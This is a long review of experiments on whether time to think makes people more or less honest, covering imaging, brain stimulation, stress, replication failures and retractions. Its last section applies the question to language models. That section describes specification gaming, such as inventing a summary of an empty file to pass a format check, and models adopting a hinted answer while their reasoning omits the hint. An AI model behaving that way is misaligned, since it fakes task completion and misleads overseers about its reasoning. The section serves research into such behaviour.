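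Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2022), in *Cognitive control and dishonesty*, call a person's usual response their moral default. They argue that cognitive control, the ability to hold back one response in favour of another, lets people override this default but doesn't in itself make them honest or dishonest. Cheaters therefore need control to be honest, and honest people need it to cheat. If this is right, the Will account describes cheaters and the Grace account describes honest people.

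### How opposite effects can cancel out

Suppose 10% of people with an honest default cheat under a deadline, and 20% cheat when they have time to think. Suppose also that time to think reduces cheating from 70% to 55% among people with a dishonest default. The table shows what researchers would see in three samples of 100 people.

| Honest by default | Dishonest by default | Cheat under a deadline | Cheat with time to think |
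|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| 80 | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| 20 | 80 | 58 | 48 |

If *h* is the share of people with an honest default, the average effect of time is 10*h* − 15(1 − *h*) percentage points, which is zero when *h* is 60%. Three laboratories with different values of *h* in their samples could therefore report no effect, more cheating and less cheating, even if time affects each type of person the same way in all three.

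This might explain why the experiments conflict, but it could also fit almost any other set of results, because researchers rarely know how many people in their samples are honest by default. To test it, they would have to measure each person's default first and then vary how much that person can deliberate.

### Brain activity during honest and dishonest choices

The idea came from a brain-imaging study in which Greene and Paxton scanned 35 participants during the coin-flip task. Participants could lie about their predictions on 70 flips worth $3 to $7 each, but not on another 70, for which they had recorded their predictions in advance. The researchers compared the 14 people they had classed as dishonest, who claimed to be right 84% of the time, with the 14 who claimed to be right least often (52%). By the formula for estimating lies, the dishonest group lied on about 68% of the flips they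 had lost and accepted the rest of their losses.

When the honest group accepted a loss they could have avoided by lying, their brain scans showed no more activity than when they accepted an unavoidable loss. They were no slower either, taking 556 milliseconds to accept an avoidable loss and 580 to accept an unavoidable one. All 14 said afterwards that they had known they could cheat. The dishonest group took 800 milliseconds to accept an avoidable loss and 611 to accept an unavoidable one, and they showed extra activity in prefrontal regions used for self-control when the loss was avoidable.

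The dishonest group's results partly fit the override idea. People who usually lied seemed to need control to be honest, but they also showed extra prefrontal activity when they claimed a win that nobody could check. Claiming the win should have been their default and needed no extra control. Greene and Paxton thought the simplest explanation was that these people kept deciding whether to lie, whichever they then chose. About 60% of these unchecked wins were genuine, and there was no way to tell them from the lies.

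The honest group cheated rarely if at all, so its results can't test the other half of the idea, about what happens when honest people cheat. Greene and Paxton also acknowledged that members of this group may have fought off the temptation early in the session and then stopped thinking about it. Another imaging study, *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance*, suggests that honesty may take some effort even for people committed to it. In participants who valued honesty highly, activity in several prefrontal regions was more closely coordinated when telling the truth cost more.

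Speer and colleagues could compare honest and dishonest choices within the same person because their spot-the-difference task identifies each false claim. In their 2020 experiment, 40 people did the task in a scanner. Of the 144 picture pairs on which participants could cheat unnoticed, 72 had fewer than three differences. A completely honest participant would earn about €7.50, and one who cheated at every opportunity would earn about €35. On average, participants cheated on 26% of the 72 pairs, but half the participants cheated on 14% or less.

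The researchers focused on the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people hold back a response. More activity there went with a higher chance of cheating on that pair in people who rarely cheated, but with a higher chance of honesty in people who cheated a great deal. The override idea predicts this pattern.

But the reversal applies only to the heaviest cheaters. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of this activity on the log odds of cheating is 0.42 − 0.38*z*, where *z* appears to be the number of standard deviations by which a person's cheating exceeds the average. The effect turns negative when *z* is above 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on about 55% of the pairs. For a person who cheated an average amount, more activity still went with more cheating. The plot of this result exaggerates the contrast because it includes lines for people two and three standard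 deviations below the average, whose cheating rates would have to be below zero.

The test was also partly circular. Speer and colleagues chose the region because its activity during honest and dishonest decisions differed between frequent and infrequent cheaters. They then used the same data to test whether the link between its activity and cheating depended on how often a person cheated. When they compared the groups to find the region, they did not correct for the large number of brain locations they examined. Also, 17.5% of participants cheated only once or twice, so the evidence on what happens when very honest people cheat comes from few decisions.

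The researchers also used their model to predict cheating on pairs they had held back from the analysis. Its success does not remove these doubts, because the held-back pairs came from the same 40 people. The model may have predicted well partly because the data used to fit it showed who cheated often.

Speer and colleagues also found that when participants saw a pair with fewer than three differences, the more honest ones had more activity in brain regions linked to thinking about oneself. They suggest that these people were protecting their self-image. But the difference in activity may partly reflect disappointment, because an honest participant had to answer "no" on those pairs and lose the reward, while a frequent cheater could answer "yes" and collect it.

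### What response times can show

Evidence that lying takes effort comes mostly from experiments that time people's answers. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies in which 3,307 participants gave true and false answers on a computer. Lies took about one standard deviation longer than true answers, even after a correction for publication bias. That difference is large, but its size varied widely between studies. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews found almost no difference, but the researchers in those studies often used stopwatches and did not ask people to answer quickly.

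In most of the computer studies, however, the experimenter told people when to lie, so they had no temptation to resist. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* criticizes the 114 studies for lacking lies that people chose to tell. The results show that a false answer takes longer to produce, but this could be true even of someone whose first impulse is to cheat. They also provide little evidence about lies that people can prepare, as when someone decides before rolling a die to claim a 6.

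Foerster and colleagues disputed the claim that cheating on a die roll is automatic, citing this literature and an experiment of their own. The 28 people in their analysis each reported 12 rolls of an eight-sided die, half immediately and half after a delay, with a break midway through. Only the delayed reports before the break averaged significantly more than the 4.5 expected from honest reporting (p = .031).

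The researchers concluded that dishonesty takes more time and effort than honesty, and that longer reflection seems to counteract dishonesty. A sample of 28 people is small for those conclusions. Even if everyone were honest, at least one of the four averages tested would pass the 5% threshold about 19% of the time. The difference between immediate and delayed reports did change significantly after the break (p = .034), but familiarity with the task could explain that change as well as reflection could.

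Li and colleagues timed students who were free to cheat on a dot-counting task, and their results seem to favour the Will account. The right-hand answer always paid ten times as much as the left. In the second of two experiments, with 95 students, those who never cheated when the dots were clear took 665 milliseconds to answer when the dots were ambiguous, compared with 551 for those who did cheat. The first experiment, with 67 students, found a weaker difference in the same direction.

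The researchers suggest that the honest students were using more self-control, but those students may instead have been looking harder at the dots. A student who has decided to press the profitable button whatever the picture shows doesn't need to compare the two sides.

### Slow decisions may be hard decisions

More generally, a slow answer may not be a sign of deliberation, because people also take longer to choose when they find the options almost equally attractive. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, studied situations in which people could help others at a cost to themselves. Those who chose an intermediate amount of help took longer than those at either extreme. If fast answers were simply intuitive ones, and intuition favoured either selfishness or generosity, times should rise or fall steadily from one extreme to the other. The researchers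 argue that the conflict people feel explains the pattern better.

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) found that neither type of choice was systematically faster after accounting for how strongly people preferred one option. Changing the options on offer could also reproduce the usual difference in speed or make it disappear. Neither paper was about cheating, but the same objection applies to it.

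Suppose a person loses 100 coin flips and could lie about each one. On 50 of them the temptation is strong, and the person lies every time, after 500 milliseconds. On the other 50 the person is torn, takes 800 milliseconds, and lies half the time. The 25 honest answers all take 800 milliseconds, while the 75 lies average 600 because 50 of them are easy decisions. Honesty looks slower, as it did in Greene and Paxton's dishonest group, even though the hard decisions take equally long whether the person lies or tells the truth.

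Response times alone cannot show whether someone deliberated, though a hard choice may involve deliberation and a quick one may not. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the method, points out that even the faster of two answers may be slow enough to allow for thought.

The same objection weakens the brain-imaging evidence. Honest people and habitual cheaters are both most likely to act out of character when they feel most torn. Any brain activity that rises with the difficulty of a decision would therefore be higher when honest people cheat and when cheaters are honest. Speer and colleagues found this pattern, but it would occur even if control had no influence on the choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing people's ability to exert control and observing what they do.

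### Brain stimulation and stress

In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017) sent a weak electric current through the scalp over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. The current makes cells there more likely to fire. The 145 participants rolled a die and could misreport the results to earn more. Stimulation made people more honest.

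This is causal evidence that activity in the region can affect cheating. The average result fits the Will account, but the differences between people fit the override idea less well. According to the University of Zurich's press release, reproduced by TherapyToronto, about 8% of participants cheated whenever they could, and stimulation did not change their number. These people have the clearest dishonest default, so extra control should have helped them most. Cohn, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *Non invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior* that only people who felt a moral conflict responded.

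Control may therefore matter mainly for people who are torn about cheating. Someone who cheats without qualms has no reason to hold back, just as Greene and Paxton's honest participants may have had no temptation to resist. But the evidence on constant cheaters comes from only about 12 people (8% of 145), some of whom received the stimulation and some of whom did not. The experiment also could not show whether stimulation made some honest people cheat, because a larger fall in cheating among others would have hidden the increase.

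The stimulation did not change whether people cheated to benefit someone else, according to a research summary by FoundMyFitness, a podcast site. If the current had strengthened a general habit of telling the truth, it should have reduced that kind of cheating too. Other attempts to change deception by stimulating prefrontal regions have been few and contradictory, with negligible effects, according to *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*. At least one of them asked participants to lie, which may need different mental processes from voluntary cheating. The Zurich result still needs independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

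Experiments on stress can also test the override idea. If stress makes control harder, people should fall back on their defaults, so cheaters should cheat more and honest people less. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty*, measured how often people cheated in the first half of a session and how stress changed this in the second half. In the main analysis, stress greatly increased cheating among cheaters and slightly reduced it among honest people.

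This is better evidence than the scans. The researchers measured the default before the stress began, and chance variation would tend to pull extreme scores towards the average, not push them further apart. They left the most extreme 10% of participants out of the main analysis, reasoning that people who cheated almost always or almost never had little room to change. When they included everyone, the difference between cheaters and honest people remained significant, but the already small reduction among honest people became less clear. Stress also does more than weaken control. It may, for example, change how much people want the money.

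### Adolescents with high and low honesty

Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, measured people's default honesty and also varied how they made decisions. First, 481 adolescents properly completed a personality questionnaire about sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed. Those who scored in the top and bottom 15% then took a separate test of cheating. Each participant rolled five computerised dice and could win a 20-yuan gift card by reporting a total of at least 14. The program never produced a total above 12, so any higher report was false.

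The high-honesty group was 40 adolescents who had scored high on the questionnaire and reported their dice rolls honestly, and the low-honesty group was 40 who had scored low and lied about them. All 80 then did the spot-the-difference task, giving a quick answer under a memory load and a slower one after another look at the pictures. The table gives the average rate of false claims.

| Group | Situation | Quick answer | Slow answer | Change with deliberation |
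|---|---|---|---|---|
| High honesty | No victim | 34% | 38% | 4 points more cheating |
| Low honesty | No victim | 67% | 56% | 11 points less cheating |
| High honesty | Victim | 21% | 23% | 2 points more (p = .066) |
| Low honesty | Victim | 49% | 58% | 9 points more cheating |

When cheating had no victim, the results match the override idea. Deliberation made the high-honesty group cheat more and the low-honesty group cheat less, and both changes were significant. Because the changes partly cancelled out, false claims averaged over both groups fell only from 50.5% to 47%, which hides most of the change in the low-honesty group.

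Randomness is a poor explanation for why the two groups' slower answers were more alike. Guessing could bring the groups closer together by moving everyone towards 50%, but mistakes and guesses should have been more common in the quick answers.

The high-honesty group's results are still puzzling, because these adolescents had passed two tests of honesty yet made false claims on about a third of the pairs when there was no victim. Either the tests predicted their behaviour poorly, or some of the claims were sincere mistakes. Yin and Zhang tried to prevent mistakes by choosing pictures in which 95% of participants in an earlier trial had found all three differences within four seconds. That result shows that real differences were easy to see, but not how often people imagine a third difference when a pair has only two.

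The override idea fails for the low-honesty group when cheating has a victim. If dishonesty was their default, time to think should have helped them resist it, but they cheated more. The social-harm account fits this result better. The paper's abstract describes both groups as more honest when they relied on intuition, but the difference in the high-honesty group was small and not statistically significant.

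Yin and Zhang suggest that the sight of a victim can temporarily replace a person's usual default. If so, the idea that deliberation overrides the default could still hold, but researchers could not use a questionnaire or a dice game to establish a person's default in a different situation. They would have to measure quick responses in each new setting before predicting what deliberation would do there.

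## How far can the human evidence be trusted?

Many of the results described so far come from studies of a few dozen people, and other laboratories failed to replicate some of the best known. Small studies are especially misleading when mainly significant results are published. Bartoš (2024) estimated the extent of this selection in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*.

### How many results would hold up?

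Bartoš searched the 130 articles that Gerlach and colleagues had collected for their meta-analysis for every test of a main hypothesis about dishonesty. He could extract 286 results from 99 of the articles, and about 69% of these results were statistically significant.

He then applied z-curve, a method that estimates the power of a set of studies from how strong their significant results are. Many significant results in the dishonesty articles only just passed the threshold, which is a sign of low power.

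The expected replication rate is the share of significant results that would be significant again, in the same direction, if researchers repeated the studies exactly with new participants. Bartoš used the method to estimate this rate at 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 49%. This is close to the 36% average power that Köbis and colleagues estimated for the significant studies of intuition and lying.

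The expected discovery rate is the share of all the tests researchers ran, including unreported ones, that should have come out significant. Bartoš estimates it at 8%, with an interval from 5% to 19%. It is lower than the replication rate because tests with more power are more likely to produce significant results.

If researchers had reported every test, about 8% of the results in the articles would be significant, but 69% are. At that rate, 69 significant results would take about 840 tests and come with about 770 non-significant results. The articles report only 31 non-significant results for every 69 significant ones. Even if the rate were at the top of the interval, there would be about 290. The missing tests could include abandoned studies, extra outcome measures, or other analyses of the same data.

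The discovery rate also limits how many of the significant results can be false positives. If *d* is the discovery rate and the significance threshold is 5%, the highest possible share is

(1/*d* − 1) × 0.05/0.95.

With *d* at 8.2%, the formula gives 59%. The true share is probably lower, because the formula assumes that researchers never miss a real effect. The confidence interval runs from 22% to 100%, so the figure means little by itself.

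Bartoš also checked whether results within the same article were suspiciously alike. Chance should make the strength of the evidence vary from one test to the next, so a series of barely significant results suggests that some non-significant ones are missing. Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results that varied too little, compared with about three expected by chance.

Bartoš coded all the results himself, and he might have been quicker to record significant ones. To see how much this could matter, he replaced a quarter of his results with simulated results from well-powered, fully reported studies, which made no meaningful difference. A bigger limitation is that all the articles date from before 2019, so the analysis misses most of the recent preregistered work. It also covers every kind of hypothesis about dishonesty, few of which concern time to think.

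An average like this cannot show whether any particular study is sound. Bartoš suggests putting more trust in studies with large samples and very small p-values, and the 2012 die-roll experiments had neither.

### Signs of bias in how much people cheat

Gerlach and colleagues had looked for publication bias in a different quantity, the amount of cheating in each experiment. If journals prefer striking results, small experiments should report more extreme amounts than large ones. Correcting for this lowered the estimates for matrix tasks and die rolls and barely changed those for coin tosses, but one correction raised the estimate for deception games. Publication bias therefore does not always make people look more dishonest than they are.

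Corrections for publication bias may not work well here. Bartoš points out that journals select studies for significant test results, not for how much participants cheated, so the amount of cheating in published studies is a weaker guide to what went unpublished. On the blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argue that even coin-toss experiments differ too much for their average to mean anything. Neither objection affects comparisons between randomly assigned groups in the same experiment, which are the main evidence on how time to think affects cheating.

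The meta-analysis also raises doubts about how well laboratory cheating represents cheating elsewhere. Students made 63% of the choices, and most experiments were run in rich Western countries. With other differences taken into account, cheating was 13 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory. It was also 8 points lower when experimenters misled participants, perhaps because suspicious participants behave as if someone is watching. Several experiments on visible victims used an invented partner or an assistant playing a part, so suspicion could have affected their results too.

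### What happened to ego depletion

Much of the evidence that Köbis and colleagues combined depends on ego depletion. The first major meta-analysis of it covered 198 comparisons and found a medium-sized effect. But as *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts, Carter and McCullough obtained the data and found substantial publication bias. When they corrected for it, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

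Groups of laboratories have since run preregistered tests of ego depletion. *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset* lists three such projects, which estimated the effect at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even the largest of these effects.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Each laboratory used one of two tasks meant to wear down self-control, then measured self-control on another task. The planned analysis found an effect of 0.06, which was not significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the effect the researchers had specified in advance. When the researchers included the participants they had excluded, the effect was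 0.08 and significant, and the data no longer favoured either hypothesis.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, do not accept the project as a test of ego depletion. A null result is indeed ambiguous, because the first task may not have tired people. The effect seemed larger among participants who reported more fatigue, but this finding was exploratory, and the researchers could not randomly assign how tired people felt.

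For research on honesty, a very small depletion effect is almost as damaging as none. If a tiring task barely weakens self-control on tests designed to measure it, it can hardly cause much cheating that way. Köbis and colleagues found that intuition increased lying by 0.26 standard deviations when the victim was abstract, more than twice the largest of the three depletion estimates. This is less of a problem for experiments that kept people from sleeping or eating, since hunger and lack of sleep may affect honesty in other ways.

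### Retracted papers

Journals have also retracted dishonesty papers over problems with their data. In 2021, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. The paper claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. All five had already worked with Kristal, Whillans and colleagues on *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End* (2020), which repeated one of the experiments with a much larger sample and found no such effect. The retraction followed concerns that data in the 2012 paper were fabricated, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

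Bartoš cites two more retractions, both by *Psychological Science* in 2023. "Evil Genius?", a 2014 paper by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, claimed that dishonesty makes people more creative. The other paper, also co-written by Gino, was about feeling inauthentic and only loosely concerned dishonesty. In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) had presented evidence that someone had tampered with the data in one of the "Evil Genius?" studies. They added that, as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect those data. Gino has denied falsifying data.

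The 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely that introduced self-concept maintenance has not been retracted, but its journal published an expression of concern in 2024 about whether the results can be replicated. Retraction Watch reports that *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in September 2026, though that paper was about deadlines and procrastination, not honesty.

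Some of the studies that Gerlach and colleagues pooled share an author with the retracted papers. They include the 2008 paper, whose authors Mazar and Ariely also co-wrote the signing paper, and a 2013 paper by Gino, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber. A shared author does not show that a study is faulty, especially when a different person collected the data. A few bad papers also could not explain the low replication rate, which hardly changed when Bartoš replaced a quarter of his results with sound ones. Nobody who co-wrote the retracted papers worked on the main deadline experiments.

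### Does a deadline reveal people's intuition?

Even an honest, well-powered experiment can mislead if its deadline does something other than prevent deliberation. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, tested for this with a six-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. If a deadline makes people rely on intuition, they should give more of those answers. The 598 participants had no time limit, a 30-second limit per question, or a compulsory 60-second wait. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's regressions.

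| Answer | No limit | 30-second limit | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 36% | 49% |
| Wrong and tempting | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Wrong in some other way | 14% | 20% | 12% |

The deadline hardly changed the share of tempting answers and mainly led people to make other mistakes. The increase in other mistakes is the only change in the table that is clearly larger than chance would explain, after accounting for each person answering six questions. The researchers suggest that time pressure may confuse people more than it makes them rely on intuition, although the tempting answers may also be a poor measure of intuition.

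Confusion can make people look more or less honest, depending on the task. Suppose 10% of hurried people click at random and the rest lie 20% of the time, as they would without a deadline. In a game with two possible messages, the measured rate of lying is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%, or 23%, so the deadline seems to increase lying. On a die roll, random reports average 3.5, the same as honest ones, so the same confusion would make a group of cheaters look more honest.

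People who don't read the instructions carefully can also make the groups unequal. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* describes an experiment in which a very short deadline reduced cooperation. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, and the deadline group had 127 fewer people than the group that had to wait. The researchers calculated that the result would stop being statistically significant only if at least 60% of the missing people would have cooperated. They thought this unlikely, because fewer than half of the remaining participants cooperated. Few of the honesty experiments include such a check.

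The deadlines may also be too long to prevent thought. Bilancini and colleagues note that psychologists who study automatic responses use limits of a few hundred milliseconds, while most of the honesty experiments allow 5 to 20 seconds.

### How excluding slow people can create an effect

Research on cooperation gives the clearest example of what can go wrong. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more to a group when they had to decide quickly. Their work supported the social heuristics hypothesis, which Capraro later applied to honesty. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people.

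Each participant received $4, or a similar sum in local currency, and decided how much to put into a pot shared with three others. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so every 2 cents a person gave earned each member of the group 1 cent. Half the participants had to decide in less than 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long.

About 66% of the people given a deadline missed it, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. The table shows how much more of their money the hurried group gave than the group told to wait, in percentage points.

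| People in the analysis | 2012 experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The replication found no effect when the analysis included everyone (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9 points), but a difference of more than 10 points when it left out the people who broke the time limits.

This can happen even if the deadline affects no one. Suppose that a third of people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, and the rest decide slowly and give 55%. Random assignment puts the same mix into both groups, so each gives 60% on average. If the researchers then drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick, generous people remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 70%. The group that had to wait loses almost nobody and stays near 60%. In the Hungarian laboratory, for example, exclusions cut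 the hurried group from 101 people to 20 and raised its average contribution from 86% to 96%.

Including everyone could also hide a real effect on those who obeyed the deadline, because people who ignored it dilute its effect. But dilution cannot explain these results. If the deadline had raised giving by 10.4 points among the 34% who met it and had not affected anyone else, the whole group's average would have risen by about 3.5 points, which is well outside the confidence interval. An effect of up to about 5 points among those who met the deadline remains possible.

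The problem is smaller when most people keep to the time limits. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a later experiment on cooperation, the results were nearly the same whether or not the analysis included people who had missed the limits.

Excluding late answers could bias honesty experiments in either direction, because slow people may be working out a lie or resisting temptation. The die-roll experiments of 2012 excluded only six people in total, and Konrad and colleagues excluded too few people for this bias to reverse their result under plausible assumptions. Capraro and colleagues avoided the bias in their 2018 deception game by keeping late answers.

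### Which findings have the strongest support?

The table ranks the main findings from best supported to least supported. Findings rank higher if they come from large, preregistered or repeated experiments, and lower if they depend on small samples or a disputed method. The ranking reflects confidence in the result itself, which is often easier to establish than its cause.

| Finding | Main support | Main weakness |
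|---|---|---|
| Many people stay honest when they could cheat unseen | Hundreds of experiments with several kinds of task | The share varies widely between tasks and settings |
| A short deadline does not cause a large increase in cheating on a private die roll | Two preregistered replications with 725 people, and later online experiments | A small effect is still possible, and the deadlines may not prevent thought |
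| In one deception game, people lie less in a hurry than after a forced wait | Repeated experiments with about 2,400 people | One game, and no group that answered at its own pace |
| People need time to notice an unexpected chance to cheat | One randomised experiment, with 305 people in the main comparison | No independent replication, and awareness is self-reported |
| Deliberation makes honest people cheat more and cheaters cheat less | An experiment on stress and another with 80 selected adolescents | The pattern among adolescents changed when there was a victim |
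| Intuition increases cheating when the victim is abstract | An average of 57 varied comparisons | Signs of bias, heavy use of depletion, and no effect in a later preregistered test |
| More time increases cheating by helping people find excuses | Separate experiments on time and on excuses | No experiment has shown that extra time produces the excuses |
| Using up self-control makes people cheat | Small experiments with tiring tasks | Large projects found little or no ego depletion |

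## What would count as giving a language model time to think?

Psychologists limit deliberation by limiting time. Time is a poor measure of deliberation for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the model's speed depends on the hardware. Researchers instead vary how much text the model writes before it gives a final answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use what it has already written as working notes.

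In a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that GPT-3, an early language model, often made the same mistake. A model that writes out the calculation first has a better chance of getting it right.

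Written working of this kind is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning for this, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reasoning budget is how much text the model may or must write before it answers.

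### A loophole in an office task

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking or exploiting a loophole, means satisfying a task's literal terms, or scoring well on it, in a way its author did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a harmless example. A model has to complete several small tasks and save its answers. One task is to summarise an article, but the article file is empty. The instructions mention that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. The model can report the missing article, or it can invent a summary and pass the check.

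The die-under-cup task has a similar gap, but specification gaming is broader than cheating. The researchers' definition covers any unintended action that scores well, whether or not the model represents it as breaking a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that learns to write long explanations because the scoring system treats length as a sign of quality. This fits the definition even if the explanations contain nothing false.

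### Ways to change how much a model reasons

Researchers have several substitutes for a deadline, and each one changes something besides the amount of reasoning.

| Treatment | Closest human treatment | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | A very short deadline | The model and the task | A reasoning model may be in a situation it rarely met in training |
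| The prompt or a setting asks for more or less reasoning | An instruction to think carefully | The model and the task | The request may hint at the answer, and the model may not follow it |
| Software cuts the reasoning off or prolongs it | A deadline or a forced delay | The model, the task and the reasoning up to that point | An abrupt stop may confuse the model, and a prompt to continue may suggest a mistake |
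| Researchers compare a reasoning model with a version not trained to reason | None | The task, and sometimes the starting model | Everything else the model learned in training |

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) required models to answer immediately. They gave the models a dilemma with two options, A and B, and measured the probability of each letter as the very next token. This is stricter than giving people a deadline, because people can usually still think before they answer, while the models could not write any reasoning. But the models had already processed the whole dilemma, so this removes only the written part of their deliberation.

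In other conditions, Yuan and colleagues told the models to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, which varied the length of reasoning while holding training fixed. Most of these models could follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that developers have trained to reason at length.

A model may reason for longer or shorter than it is asked to. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) combined token limits with phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, but the link was modest. A phrase such as "think harder" may also suggest that the question is difficult, as Capraro's instruction to think carefully might have done.

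To avoid such hints, the researchers also collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, then compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. But as with human response times, an answer may be long because the reasoning went wrong. The two methods can also give different results. In one test, models had to count two objects while ignoring irrelevant sentences. With five of these sentences, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The researchers saw no such fall when they set the budget.

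Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, is a closer match to a deadline. Their software either ends the reasoning early or, when the model is about to stop, adds the word "Wait" to keep it going. Prolonging the reasoning this way raised their model's score on a competition mathematics test from 50% to 57%. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a variant that repeats the word until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. In a test of honesty, however, adding "Wait" could prompt the model to lie, as the offer to revise seemed to do with people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

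### Why training confounds the comparison

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model is the method least like setting a deadline. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made this comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, gave the points away in 95 of 100 trials, while the company's reasoning model o1 did so in 16. But when they switched on extended reasoning in a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving fell only from 100 trials to 96.

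The much larger drop between the OpenAI models may come from differences in their training rather than from the reasoning o1 wrote before each choice. Li and Shirado assumed that the two models shared a foundation because OpenAI released them within months of each other. But reasoning can have a large effect without any new training, at least in a related game about contributing to a group. In that game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning.

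Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using four pairs of models in which developers had trained the second model from the first. But reasoning training changes several things together, so a difference within a pair can't be attributed to time to think alone. The model writes more, becomes more capable and picks up whatever habits earned high scores. Some of the less trained models made so little progress on the harder tasks that they never reached the loophole. The researchers also could not tell how much of the difference came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

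Switching reasoning on or off within one model removes most of this confounding, and Halimeh and colleagues used this method for an explicit dual-process comparison. They had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some versions of the store preselected a product, which should influence choices through intuition. Others marked a product as popular with other shoppers, which should influence choices through deliberation. Reasoning lowered the estimated chance of buying the preselected product from about 92% to 86%, but raised the chance of buying the popular one from about 96% to 98%. Reasoning made no clear difference when the store used neither influence.

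The experiment was not about honesty, and the second change is small because almost every choice already followed the crowd. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning corrects every bias. Halimeh and colleagues draw a parallel with human thinking only in behaviour, and caution that comparing a model with its reasoning on and off is not like comparing more and less reflective people.

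### Four predictions

The human experiments suggest four ways in which reasoning could affect specification gaming: noticing, excuses, restraint and defaults.

People with a minute to think were more likely to realise that they could lie about their wheel-of-fortune income. If noticing works similarly in models, longer reasoning should uncover more loopholes. The effect should be largest when a loophole is hard to find and should mostly disappear when the instructions reveal it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built tasks of both kinds. In one, the prompt identifies which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will earn the most points. In another, the model writes code and must work out from feedback that one of the tests requires a wrong result.

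If reasoning helps a model find excuses, it should increase gaming mainly where a rule is unclear and finding a convenient reading takes some thought. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied something similar by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions given to three small models. The models often switched to the suggested answer while writing reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They did this more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, perhaps because questions with less clear-cut answers leave more room to justify the suggested one.

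However, Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict the switch from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, about as well as another model could after reading the finished chain of thought. The model may therefore already favour the suggested answer before it starts reasoning, and use the reasoning only to justify it. If so, a larger reasoning budget would produce longer justifications without increasing gaming.

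Under the Restraint account, the counterpart of the Will account, a model's immediate response is to exploit the loophole, and reasoning lets it reconsider. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that this requires exploits to be "instinctual" and the model's reasoning to tend towards what people want. If exploits instead come from the reasoning, a larger reasoning budget should make them more common.

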